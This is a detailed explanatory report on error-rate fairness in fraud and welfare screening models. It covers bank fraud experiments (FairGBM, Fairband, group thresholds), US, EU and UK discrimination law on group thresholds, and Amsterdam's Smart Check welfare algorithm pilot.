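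### The bank account data

The bank's records are private. In *Turning the Tables*, Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) released a public imitation of them called Bank Account Fraud. They added random noise to eight months of real applications, trained a generative model on the result, and used it to produce six datasets of one million invented applications each. Every application has 30 features, such as income, employment status and how many people have recently applied from the same postcode.

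In the base dataset, 23% of applicants are over 50. Their fraud rate is 1.8%, compared with 0.9% for younger applicants. Jesus and colleagues suggest that fraudsters pose as older people because banks give older customers more credit. If so, honest older applicants come under suspicion partly because fraudsters claim to be their age. The other five datasets vary the size of the groups, their fraud rates, or how easy the fraud is to spot.

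The standard test is to train a model on the first six months, set the threshold so that it refuses 5% of legitimate applicants, and measure the share of fraud it catches in the last two months. The fairness measure is the lower of the two age groups' false positive rates divided by the higher, so 1 means equality. Jesus and colleagues trained 100 models without a fairness requirement, and those that caught the most fraud had a ratio of around 0.3. At an overall rate of 5%, that ratio means refusing about 11% of legitimate older applicants and 3% of younger ones.

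The bank had screened these applicants only lightly, which reduces but doesn't remove the problem that a bank never learns whether someone it rejected was honest.

### Separate thresholds after training

The simplest method leaves the model unchanged and gives each age group its own threshold. To set the thresholds, the bank takes a sample of past applications that weren't used in training and whose outcomes it knows. Within each group, it finds the score that 5% of the legitimate applicants reach or exceed, and uses that score as the threshold. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 5%, so the bank meets both its overall limit and predictive equality.

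Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that no method can do better than thresholds if the scores are accurate estimates of risk. But the thresholds have to be estimated from a limited sample. Jiang and Dobriban (2025) warn in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* that these estimates can be very sensitive to noise, and that it may be impossible to satisfy the fairness requirement in a small sample.

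Jiang and Dobriban's method handles several fairness criteria at once. Each threshold gives a group a pair of rates: its false positive rate and the share of its actual positives that the system flags. Choosing between thresholds at random makes every pair in between achievable too. The method first finds the best achievable pair for each group, given the largest gap between groups that the agency will tolerate on each criterion. It then randomizes between thresholds to reach those pairs while changing as few of the original decisions as possible.

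### A constraint during training

A bank may not want to look up an applicant's age group for each decision. *FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) instead builds predictive equality into gradient boosting, a standard way to learn from tables of data. Gradient boosting adds small decision trees to a model one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. To work out the correction, the algorithm must calculate how a slight change in each person's score would affect the total error.

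The number of false positives is no help with this. A legitimate applicant counts as 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so a slight change in the score almost never changes the count. FairGBM therefore replaces the count with a smooth stand-in. For a legitimate applicant whose score is f, measured as the log-odds of fraud, the stand-in is

log(1 + e^f).

| Predicted chance of fraud | False positive count at a 50% threshold | Stand-in |
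|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.51 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.92 |
| 95% | 1 | 3.00 |

The slope of the stand-in equals the predicted chance of fraud, so training acts most strongly on the legitimate applicants with the highest scores. But two groups can have the same average stand-in and different false positive rates, because one legitimate applicant with a 95% predicted chance of fraud adds about as much to the stand-in as six at 40%, although only the first is a false positive.

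FairGBM deals with this by using the stand-in to adjust the model and the real count to decide how much pressure to apply. Training starts with a fairness weight λ of zero and then repeats two steps:

1. Add a tree that reduces the prediction error plus λ times the gap between the groups' average stand-ins.
2. Count the actual false positives in each group, and raise λ in proportion to the gap between their rates.

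Computer scientists describe this as a game between two players, one of whom picks the model while the other picks λ. With more than two groups, each gap gets its own λ. The agency chooses only how large a gap to allow, and training finds λ, whereas with the cost formula the agency has to choose λ itself.

The constraint applies only at a threshold of 50%, so a model that satisfies it there may violate it at other thresholds. Cruz and colleagues therefore added the bank's 5% limit as another constraint, which shifts the scores until a 50% threshold corresponds to that limit. The scores then no longer estimate the probability of fraud, so nobody can infer the cost weight w from the threshold. The method is mathematically guaranteed to come close to the best solution only if it uses a random number of the trees for each applicant, but using all the trees every time gave similar results in practice.

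### Choosing among many models

Models that catch about the same amount of fraud can treat the groups quite differently. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*, take advantage of this with a search method called Fairband. Before training a model, an engineer has to fix many settings, including the type of model, its size and how to sample the data. Fairband tries many combinations and gives each resulting model the score

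α × accuracy + (1 − α) × fairness.

At the bank, accuracy means the share of fraud caught and fairness means the ratio of false positive rates. Fairband starts by training 81 random combinations on about 1% of the data. It keeps the highest-scoring third, trains those on three times as much data, and repeats this until one combination has been trained on all the data. It then reruns the whole process several times, each time starting with fewer combinations and more data. The method assumes that a model that scores well early in training will still score well at the end.

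The bank can fix α in advance or let Fairband adjust it with the formula

α = 0.5 + 0.5 × (average fairness − average accuracy).

If the models so far average 0.6 on accuracy and 0.4 on fairness, α drops to 0.4 and the search puts more weight on fairness. This is convenient, but it bases the trade-off between accuracy and fairness on two averages rather than on a judgment about how bad it is to miss a fraud or refuse an honest customer.

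The methods also differ in when they need to know which group someone belongs to.

| Method | While building the system | When deciding about a person |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | For a sample with known outcomes | Always |
| FairGBM | For every training record | Only if group is one of the model's inputs |
| Fairband | For the data used to compare models | Only if group is one of the model's inputs |

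### What it cost the bank

Both teams tested their models on the bank's real applications, not on the public imitation. The table shows averages on data new to the models. LightGBM is the ordinary gradient-boosting program that FairGBM modifies. The percentage after each name is the weight given to catching fraud when choosing among trained models.

| Method | Fraud caught | Ratio of false positive rates |
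|---|---|---|
| *Fairband experiment (2020)* | | |
| Search for accuracy alone | 69.0% | 0.44 |
| Fairband, automatic α | 62.6% | 0.75 |
| *FairGBM experiment (2022)* | | |
| LightGBM, 95% | 67.3% | 0.36 |
| LightGBM, 50% | 55.8% | 0.78 |
| FairGBM, 95% | 66.6% | 0.80 |
| FairGBM, 75% | 65.9% | 0.88 |
| FairGBM, 50% | 64.7% | 0.90 |

FairGBM raised the ratio from 0.36 to 0.80 and caught only 0.7 percentage points less fraud, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing a fairer model from those that ordinary training produced reduced fraud detection much more. Fairband caught 6.4 points less fraud at a ratio of 0.75, and LightGBM caught 11.5 points less at 0.78.

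Suppose that 100,000 people apply and a fifth of them are older. The fraud rate is 2% among older applicants and 1% among younger ones, roughly as in the bank's data, and the overall false positive rate stays at 5%.

| | Ratio 0.36 | Ratio 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Older applicants wrongly refused | 2,010 (10.3%) | 1,170 (6.0%) |
| Younger applicants wrongly refused | 2,930 (3.7%) | 3,770 (4.8%) |
| Total wrongly refused | 4,940 | 4,940 |

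The fairer system shifts about 840 wrongful refusals from older to younger people and misses about eight more of the 1,200 frauds. The total number of honest people refused stays the same because the bank's limit fixes it. The system misses few additional frauds because the applicants it newly accepts and those it newly refuses have similar fraud risks. If the bank had simply stopped refusing one group and started refusing another, the group it accepted would have been only about one percentage point more likely to be fraudsters than the group it refused.

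The ratio of 0.80 has a standard deviation of 0.09, so a single model trained this way could easily fail an 80% test. Fairband's results on COMPAS data show that the ratio can be unreliable when there are few records. With a false positive rate of only 2%, its models had a ratio of 0.97 between racial groups on the data used to choose them, but 0.42 on new data. That was still better than the 0.24 from a search for accuracy alone.

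A poor model can also have a good ratio of false positive rates between groups. Cruz and colleagues tested a grid search from the Fairlearn library, which trains models with different weights on the errors and keeps the one with the best trade-off. The model it kept had a ratio of 0.98 at the bank but caught only 24% of the fraud.

Another approach is to change the training data, as Amsterdam did for its welfare-fraud model. In *Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2023) trained one model to predict fraud in the bank's applications and another to predict the applicant's age group. They then gave more weight to applications for which both models' predictions were uncertain. Training on these should help the final model learn something new about fraud without learning much about age. They report that fairness rose by up to 40 points while performance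 fell by less than one point. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because they used the test results to choose the best trade-offs.

None of these experiments included separate thresholds for each age group, the best method in theory when risk estimates are accurate.

### What makes the price high or low

How much accuracy is lost depends partly on why the groups' false positive rates differ. To investigate this, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, assigned the bank's applicants to two invented groups, A and B, so that they could control exactly how the groups differed. They trained six kinds of model without any fairness requirement and kept the overall false positive rate at 5%.

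In one experiment, group A had two or four times as much fraud as group B, but the groups were otherwise alike. The models wrongly flagged more of group A's honest members and missed fewer of its fraudsters. Removing the group from the model's inputs was enough to balance the error rates, because honest members of the two groups had the same features and a model that didn't know the group could not treat them differently. The bank loses only the information that one group commits more fraud here.

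In another experiment, both groups had the same fraud rate, but fraud in group A was harder to detect. The model was more likely to flag honest members of group A than those of group B, and also more likely to miss A's fraudsters. Removing group membership from the inputs widened the gap in false positive rates. Without better data on group A, a bank can equalise the rates only by catching even fewer of A's fraudsters or by refusing more of B's honest customers. Either option is expensive, and the money might be better spent on finding features that distinguish honest applicants from fraudsters in group A.

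Errors in the training data can also create a gap in false positive rates. When Pombal and colleagues relabelled some of group A's honest applicants as fraudsters, doubling the group's apparent fraud rate, the models flagged more of its honest members. Correcting such labels would improve both accuracy and equality. A difference in group size had no effect on average, but when one group made up only 1% of applicants, the ratio of the groups' false positive rates varied widely from sample to sample.

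Real groups usually differ in several of these ways at once, so the difference in fraud rates is a poor predictor of the gap in false positive rates. The older group had nearly five times as much fraud as the younger group in one of the public datasets, and twice as much in the base dataset. Jesus and colleagues were surprised that the ratio of false positive rates was about the same in both.

In *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models*, Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues (2024) trained LightGBM on two synthetic datasets to detect fraudulent card payments, and compared the results for men and women. Removing gender from the inputs also failed to reduce the gaps here, probably because other features were correlated with it.

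Kamalaruban and colleagues counted any gap above 0.05 as significant bias. The absolute difference between men's and women's false positive rates was below that threshold, but the relative difference was above it. The only remedy they tested was removing gender, so their audit doesn't show how much closing the gap would reduce accuracy.

### Adding human reviewers

Banks often have staff check suspicious applications, but there is little evidence from real reviewers on whether this corrects a model's unequal mistakes. For the FiFAR dataset, Alves and colleagues added 50 simulated fraud analysts to the public bank data. The system automatically refuses the riskiest 5% of applications, distributes the next riskiest among the analysts at random, and accepts the rest. The cost in the table is w × FP + FN, where w is about 0.054.

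| Who decides | Cost | Ratio of false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 918 | 0.33 |
| Model and a mixed team | 750 | 0.29 |
| Model and standard analysts | 731 | 0.31 |
| Model and analysts who tend to follow its score | 814 | 0.39 |
| Model and analysts biased against older applicants | 712 | 0.20 |

Every team reduced the cost, but most made the ratio slightly worse. This is partly because the analysts see only applications below the automatic cutoff, so they can refuse more people but can't reverse the model's refusals. A bank that wanted analysts to protect honest older customers would also have to send them the applications the model refused.

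The biased team had the lowest cost and by far the worst ratio, so a bank that monitored only its costs would have no reason to replace it. Alves and colleagues also tried predicting each analyst's errors and assigning cases accordingly. With the mixed team, this raised the ratio to between 0.31 and 0.37 but increased the cost slightly. The simulation assumes the analysts' biases and skills, so these results illustrate what could happen rather than how real staff behave.

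### Evidence from other fields

Narla (2026) tested separate thresholds for each group, which the bank experiments left out. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports eight evaluations of Fairlearn's tool for setting them, in fields including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. The tool equalised either the groups' selection rates or both of their error rates. Narla didn't test predictive equality on its own, but the practical problems are much the same.

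Thresholds meant to equalise selection rates sometimes widened the gap. Narla counted each combination of dataset and model as one case. Where the gap started above 20 percentage points, the thresholds narrowed it in 9 of 14 cases. Where it started below 5 points, they widened it in 3 of 4. In one farm-loan model, for example, the gap between types of business grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points. When the gap is already this small, small errors in the thresholds can easily widen it.

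Most of the failures with large initial gaps came from how Narla measured the gap or set the thresholds. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and Narla measured the gap between the two most extreme groups, however small they were. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 people raised successes from 9 to 13 out of 14.

The remaining failure involved a random forest, a type of model that can fit its training data almost perfectly. Narla had set the thresholds on that data, where the model's scores were unrealistically good. On student data, this widened the gap from 24 points to 36. Setting the thresholds on separate data reduced it to less than 1 point. An agency can avoid both problems by setting thresholds on a fresh sample that includes enough people from every group.

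In the most worrying result, a model that predicts which borrowers will default at first flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. Setting a separate threshold for each income group brought the ratio to 0.97, but the share of borrowers flagged rose from under 4% to about 40% in every group. Because only 20% of borrowers defaulted, at least a quarter of those who repaid must have been flagged, compared with at most 5% before.

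The fairness requirement may not be the main cause of that increase. The original model used a 50% threshold, while the tool chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defaulters caught and the share of good borrowers cleared. When defaults are uncommon, this amounts to a much lower w. The same change affects Narla's estimates of lost accuracy, which reached 16 percentage points in one model of law students. Narla acknowledges that the study cannot separate the effect of the new thresholds from that of the fairness requirement. A fair estimate of the requirement's effect would compare the equal-rate rule with the best single threshold at the same w, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues did for Broward County.

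Rodolfa and co-authors reported in 2021 that the trade-offs between fairness and accuracy were negligible in several public policy problems. They equalised the share of truly positive people reached in each group, not the false positive rate, so their result does not directly show how much accuracy is lost under predictive equality. It is consistent with the bank's experience that swapping people with nearly the same risk reduces accuracy only slightly. By contrast, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that completely closing the gap in false positive rates in Broward County, where the groups' risks were far apart, would increase violent crime by 7%.

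## May a decision-maker lawfully use a different threshold for each group?

When risk estimates are accurate, separate thresholds equalise false positive rates with the least loss of accuracy, but they openly treat people differently because of their group. Someone flagged under the lower threshold could object that the system would not have flagged them if they belonged to the other group. If the groups are races or sexes, discrimination law is meant to address that kind of complaint. An innocent person whose group has the higher false positive rate under a common threshold can also complain, but the law generally treats that complaint as different and weaker.

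### Treatment and impact in American law

American lawyers call the first complaint *disparate treatment*, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race. It generally requires intent. The second is *disparate impact*, where a rule that doesn't mention the trait burdens one group much more than others. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*.

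A disparate impact claim has three steps. The claimant shows that a practice affects one group more heavily, the company answers that the practice is a business necessity, and the claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative works about as well. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) notes that companies using AI often argue at the second step that their model is the most accurate possible and that the disparity is necessary for that accuracy. Measurements of how much accuracy a model loses when it is made fairer can therefore become legal evidence. A bank would struggle to call a large disparity necessary if, as in the FairGBM experiment, another model caught nearly as much fraud with much more equal false positive rates.

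Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, question the accuracy defence. They argue that rearrest records exaggerate racial differences in risk, so a constraint that makes COMPAS match those records less closely need not make it worse at predicting crime. They also say that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes. That makes their claim about accuracy hard to test, but it also gives courts a good reason not to accept accuracy on arrest data as proof of necessity.

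Public bodies must also comply with the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause. Courts apply *strict scrutiny* to explicit racial classifications, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and narrowly tailored means of serving it. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions under this test, partly because an advantage for some applicants in a competition for limited places is a disadvantage for others. Similarly, if a jail has a fixed number of beds to fill, detaining fewer people from one group means detaining more from another. Race-specific detention thresholds would very probably fail strict scrutiny. But the clause doesn't forbid the gap in false positive rates that those thresholds would close, because unequal outcomes without discriminatory intent don't violate it.

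Courts are less strict about classifications by sex than by race, and much less strict about age. But a 1991 amendment to the Civil Rights Act bans different cutoff scores on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

### Using race without separate thresholds

The law is less settled on whether developers may consider race while building a model that applies one threshold to everyone. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai discuss law professor Deborah Hellman's argument that using race to choose an algorithm's other factors is not necessarily disparate treatment.

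*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives this view some support. The Supreme Court ruled that the city of New Haven acted unlawfully when it threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because the results differed by race. It added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. By analogy, building a fairness constraint into training, or choosing the fairer of two trained models, looks legally safer than adjusting decisions afterwards.

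But the analogy may not hold for a model like the one Wilms and Heitz examined, which had in effect learned a separate threshold for each group. A court that considered such a model's behaviour as well as its inputs might see little difference between it and explicit group thresholds. Wu and colleagues describe a related criticism, that any group fairness criterion is "latent affirmative action" because it gives some groups an advantage. They add that different thresholds may be acceptable where the data are historically biased, but this is more an ethical argument than a legal defence.

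The federal government now takes the strictest view. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. The department argued that a duty to prevent unintended disparities forces developers to discriminate. According to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law*, the department said in its complaint that in zero-sum settings such as hiring, making an algorithm more favourable to one group makes it less favourable to another.

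That is true of the bank's fairer model, which shifted wrongful refusals from older to younger applicants, but not of every remedy. Better data can reduce wrongful flags in one group without adding any in another. The complaint is also one side's argument in a lawsuit, not a ruling.

### Executive order 14281 and what followed

President Trump signed executive order 14281 on April 23, 2025, to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order directs agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to review pending cases that rely on the theory. It also instructs the Attorney General to repeal or amend the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that bans racial discrimination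 in federally funded programmes. Many police forces and welfare agencies receive federal money, so Title VI matters for punitive systems.

The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025. The Interior, Transportation and Agriculture departments did the same in May and June 2026, according to a table by the law firm Ogletree. The Education Department announced the same step on July 23, according to Gibson Dunn's *DEI Task Force Update* (2026). The health department has also removed it.

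National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability Title VI Enforcement* quotes the new rule as allowing data on disparate outcomes, such as unequal false positive rates, to help prove intentional discrimination. But the Justice Department can no longer bring a Title VI case over a gap that arises under one threshold with no sign of intent. Private individuals can't either, National Law Review explains, because the Supreme Court ruled out such suits in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001).

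The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has issued a final rule ending disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* quotes a former official who hopes courts will reject the rule. The Department of Housing and Urban Development has proposed dropping its own disparate-impact regulation.

An executive order generally can't change a statute, and courts ultimately decide what each statute allows, as the law firm Baker Donelson points out in *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind*. Disparate-impact liability therefore remains in employment law, where Congress enacted it. The Justice Department argued in a June 2026 opinion that liability for disparate impact alone is unconstitutional, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026). If the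 Supreme Court agreed, the statute would no longer protect such claims.

### The European Union's two kinds of discrimination

EU law makes a similar distinction but does not require intent. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) explains that *direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably on a protected ground, whatever the motive. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary.

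Using a single threshold that produces unequal false positive rates could be indirect discrimination, so the decision-maker might have to justify it. A court would then ask whether a less unequal rule would serve the same purpose, which is close to what the experiments on lost accuracy measure. But the directives cover only certain traits and sectors.

Separate thresholds look like direct discrimination against the group with the lower threshold, but the EU's Race Equality Directive lets member states adopt specific measures to prevent or compensate for racial disadvantage. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) says that an algorithm favouring a disadvantaged group would probably be illegal in the United States but could be easier to justify under EU law. That seems right, but the exception covers measures by member states,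 so a bank or police force acting on its own could not rely on it with confidence.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in policing, credit scoring and decisions about welfare benefits. The creditworthiness entry in its high-risk list exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so the bank's fraud models might well fall outside it.

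Article 10 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. The Act does not define "bias". Meding reads Article 10 as covering the data that go into a system, not its decisions. Article 15 covers biased outputs, but only where a system keeps learning after release and its outputs could influence its later inputs.

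The Act's documentation rules come closer to covering error rates. A provider must record the metrics it used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts" and describe how accurate the system is for the specific groups on which it will be used. However, overall accuracy can hide a gap in false positive rates. Meding warns that developers can choose whichever fairness metric makes their system look good. The Act leaves the details to European standards bodies, which could still specify error rates by group.

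These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is an amendment that postponed them, citing delays in preparing the standards. They will apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by December 2, 2027 are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

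The same amendment makes it easier to look for bias in the meantime. To compare false positive rates by race, an auditor needs to know people's race, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive. The new Article 4a lets providers and users of AI systems, whether or not the systems are high-risk, use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Age and sex are not sensitive data in this sense, so a bank can compare age groups without Article 4a.

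The permission seems better suited to methods such as FairGBM, which let a developer delete the group data after training. Separate thresholds need such data for every new decision, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete them after correcting the bias. For organisations covered only by the extension, Article 4a expressly creates no duty to check for bias.

### Britain's duty to find out

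British public bodies have had such a duty for longer. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, the *public sector equality duty*, requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The Court of Appeal applied it to face matching in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). South Wales Police had been scanning crowds with software that compared each face with a watchlist and alerted officers to possible matches. Edward Bridges challenged deployments in 2017 and 2018, arguing among other things that the force had never properly considered whether the software made more mistakes about women and ethnic minorities.

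The force relied on a review by one of its officers, who looked at 290 alerts and saw no bias.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 188 | 102 |
| Correct | 64 | 18 |
| Wrong | 124 | 84 |
| Share of alerts that were wrong | 66% | 82% |

He also found that 98.5% of the people wrongly matched were white. The judges said these were the wrong statistics because he didn't know the race or sex of everyone the cameras had scanned. In risk-score terms, he could calculate the false discovery rate but not the false positive rate, which requires the number of innocent people in each group who walked past. The force said it could not have that number because, to protect people's privacy, it almost immediately deleted the images of those who did not match. The court accepted this but said that the software might still have a built-in bias and that someone needed to test for it.

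The court also rejected the force's other defences. The force said that two people, including at least one police officer, had to agree before anyone acted on a match, but the judges noted that people also misidentify others. The manufacturer had refused to disclose details of its training data for commercial reasons, which the court called understandable but said did not relieve the force of its own duty. The force had breached that duty because it had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software had no unacceptable racial or sex bias.

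The court did not find that the software was biased, and Bridges had not claimed that it was. The judges said the duty concerns process, not outcome, and requires only reasonable steps. Once a public body has considered the evidence rigorously, it decides how much weight to give equality. A force that measured a gap in false positive rates and considered it properly could therefore keep using the software without breaching section 149.

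It might still face a claim under the Act's separate bans on direct and indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination has a justification test similar to the EU's, while direct racial discrimination has no general justification. The Act permits proportionate measures to help disadvantaged groups, but this probably would not cover a different matching threshold for each race. Such a system would also have to guess the race of every passer-by. Raising the threshold for everyone avoids both problems, though it may leave a gap between the groups' false positive rates.

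### Measuring, correcting and naming a metric

None of the three regimes expressly requires decision-makers to equalize false positive rates, or even to measure them. Britain comes closest to requiring measurement, because the court in *Bridges* rejected figures that lacked the denominator needed to calculate those rates.

| | Must anyone measure false positive rates by group? | May they correct a gap? | Does the law name a metric? |
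|---|---|---|---|
| United States | There is no general federal duty. | Separate racial thresholds are very probably unlawful for public bodies. Race-aware design is disputed. | Only selection rates, in the contested four-fifths guideline. |
| European Union | Not by name. From December 2027, high-risk providers must check data for bias and document possible discriminatory impacts. | Yes, and sensitive data may be used under strict conditions. Separate thresholds risk being direct discrimination. | No |
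| United Kingdom | Not by name, but public bodies must take reasonable steps to check for bias. | Yes, by changes that apply to everyone. Separate racial thresholds are probably unlawful. | No |

The legal risks of separate thresholds give agencies a reason to prefer better data or a fairer model with one threshold for everyone, even where separate thresholds would reduce accuracy less. The groups' false positive rates may still differ, so an agency that takes this approach has to measure them again once the system is in use.

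## What happened when Amsterdam tried to spread wrongful welfare flags evenly?

In 2019, Amsterdam began work on Smart Check, a model to screen welfare applications. It used one threshold for everyone, and the city measured its errors again once it was in use. The official in charge of social affairs stopped the project in November 2023. The public record of what went wrong is unusually good because the city let Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, audit the system. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the results, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) adds interviews with officials and critics.

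The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them finding real errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) says the aim was to keep applicants from going into debt, since people who receive too much have to pay it back, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. In its documents, the city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Officials also wanted to avoid a repeat of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the national government used an algorithm to look for fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants.

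A flag was punitive in its effects, though these aims sound assistive. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, and payments could be delayed in the meantime. A flag did not lead to automatic rejection. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model, one employee first checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

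### The model and its training data

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature raised or lowered a score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

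The algorithm learned from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. The label reflected staff judgment, not a finding of fraud, and the city admitted that staff could interpret it differently. A "false positive" here is therefore someone the algorithm flagged but whose application staff thought did not need investigating. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, said only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and called the algorithm disproportionate for that reason.

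### Four measures of the first model

Lighthouse Reports calculated these figures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | 1.53 |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | 1.70 |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | 1.29 |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | 0.84 |

By the first three measures, the model treated non-Dutch applicants more harshly. By the false discovery rate, it treated Dutch applicants more harshly, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. As in Broward County, the group with the higher false positive rate also had the higher recorded base rate. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of each group that was truly negative, so the base rates must have been about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch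 ones. These rates are close to the proportion in the training data and far above 7%, so the figures probably describe past investigations, not ordinary applicants.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too concerned with the model's efficiency. Lighthouse Reports does not explain why the city preferred the false positive share to the false positive rate, but the City of Amsterdam's fairness handbook suggests a practical reason. The city could calculate the share from just the number of wrongful flags and the size of the group, without knowing how many unflagged applications were in order.

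With base rates of 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones, it matters whether the false positive share or the false positive rate is equalized. If the share had been 13.7% in both groups, the rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones, so a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have been about 30% more likely to be flagged. The choice would probably have mattered much less among ordinary applicants, few of whom needed investigating, as with the bank's fraud model.

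### Reweighting the training data

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants, and experts re-examined the applications it flagged. By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

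The city then measured its caseworkers in the same way, which few agencies do. They had the opposite biases to the model, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. The caseworkers' bias against Dutch nationals may have contributed to the model's opposite bias. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds, fewer of those investigations would have found anything, and a model trained on the results would have learned to rate Dutch applicants as lower risk. The base rates of 60% and 47% fit this explanation, but they would also fit a real difference between the groups.

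To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other cases it did the reverse. Suppose the data contained 100 people from each group, and 60 of the non-Western and 40 of the Western cases were worth investigating. Counting each of the 60 as five sixths of a case and each of the 40 as one and a quarter would give each group a weighted total of 50. Swapping the weights for the remaining cases would also give 50 in each group. The model would then be less likely to treat a feature as a warning sign just because it was more common among non-Western applicants.

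The model did not need an applicant's nationality to score an application, so reweighting avoided the legal problem of openly setting separate thresholds. But reweighting is a correction only if the difference in the data is misleading. If non-Western applicants really did make more errors that needed investigating, the new weights would make the model underestimate their risk.

In testing it seemed to work. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and the city's tests found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between men and women remained, and the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that gap widened too. The city later said that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants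 had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average but unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Lighthouse Reports examined traits such as sex, age and citizenship one at a time, so its audit could not rule this out either.

### The live pilot

Lighthouse Reports says the model screened all incoming applications, nearly 1,600, from June to August 2023, while the Algorithm Register lists the dates as April to July. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

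The biases reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations rose, although the city had built the model to reduce them. Those prompted by the model were barely more likely to find something than those started by caseworkers.

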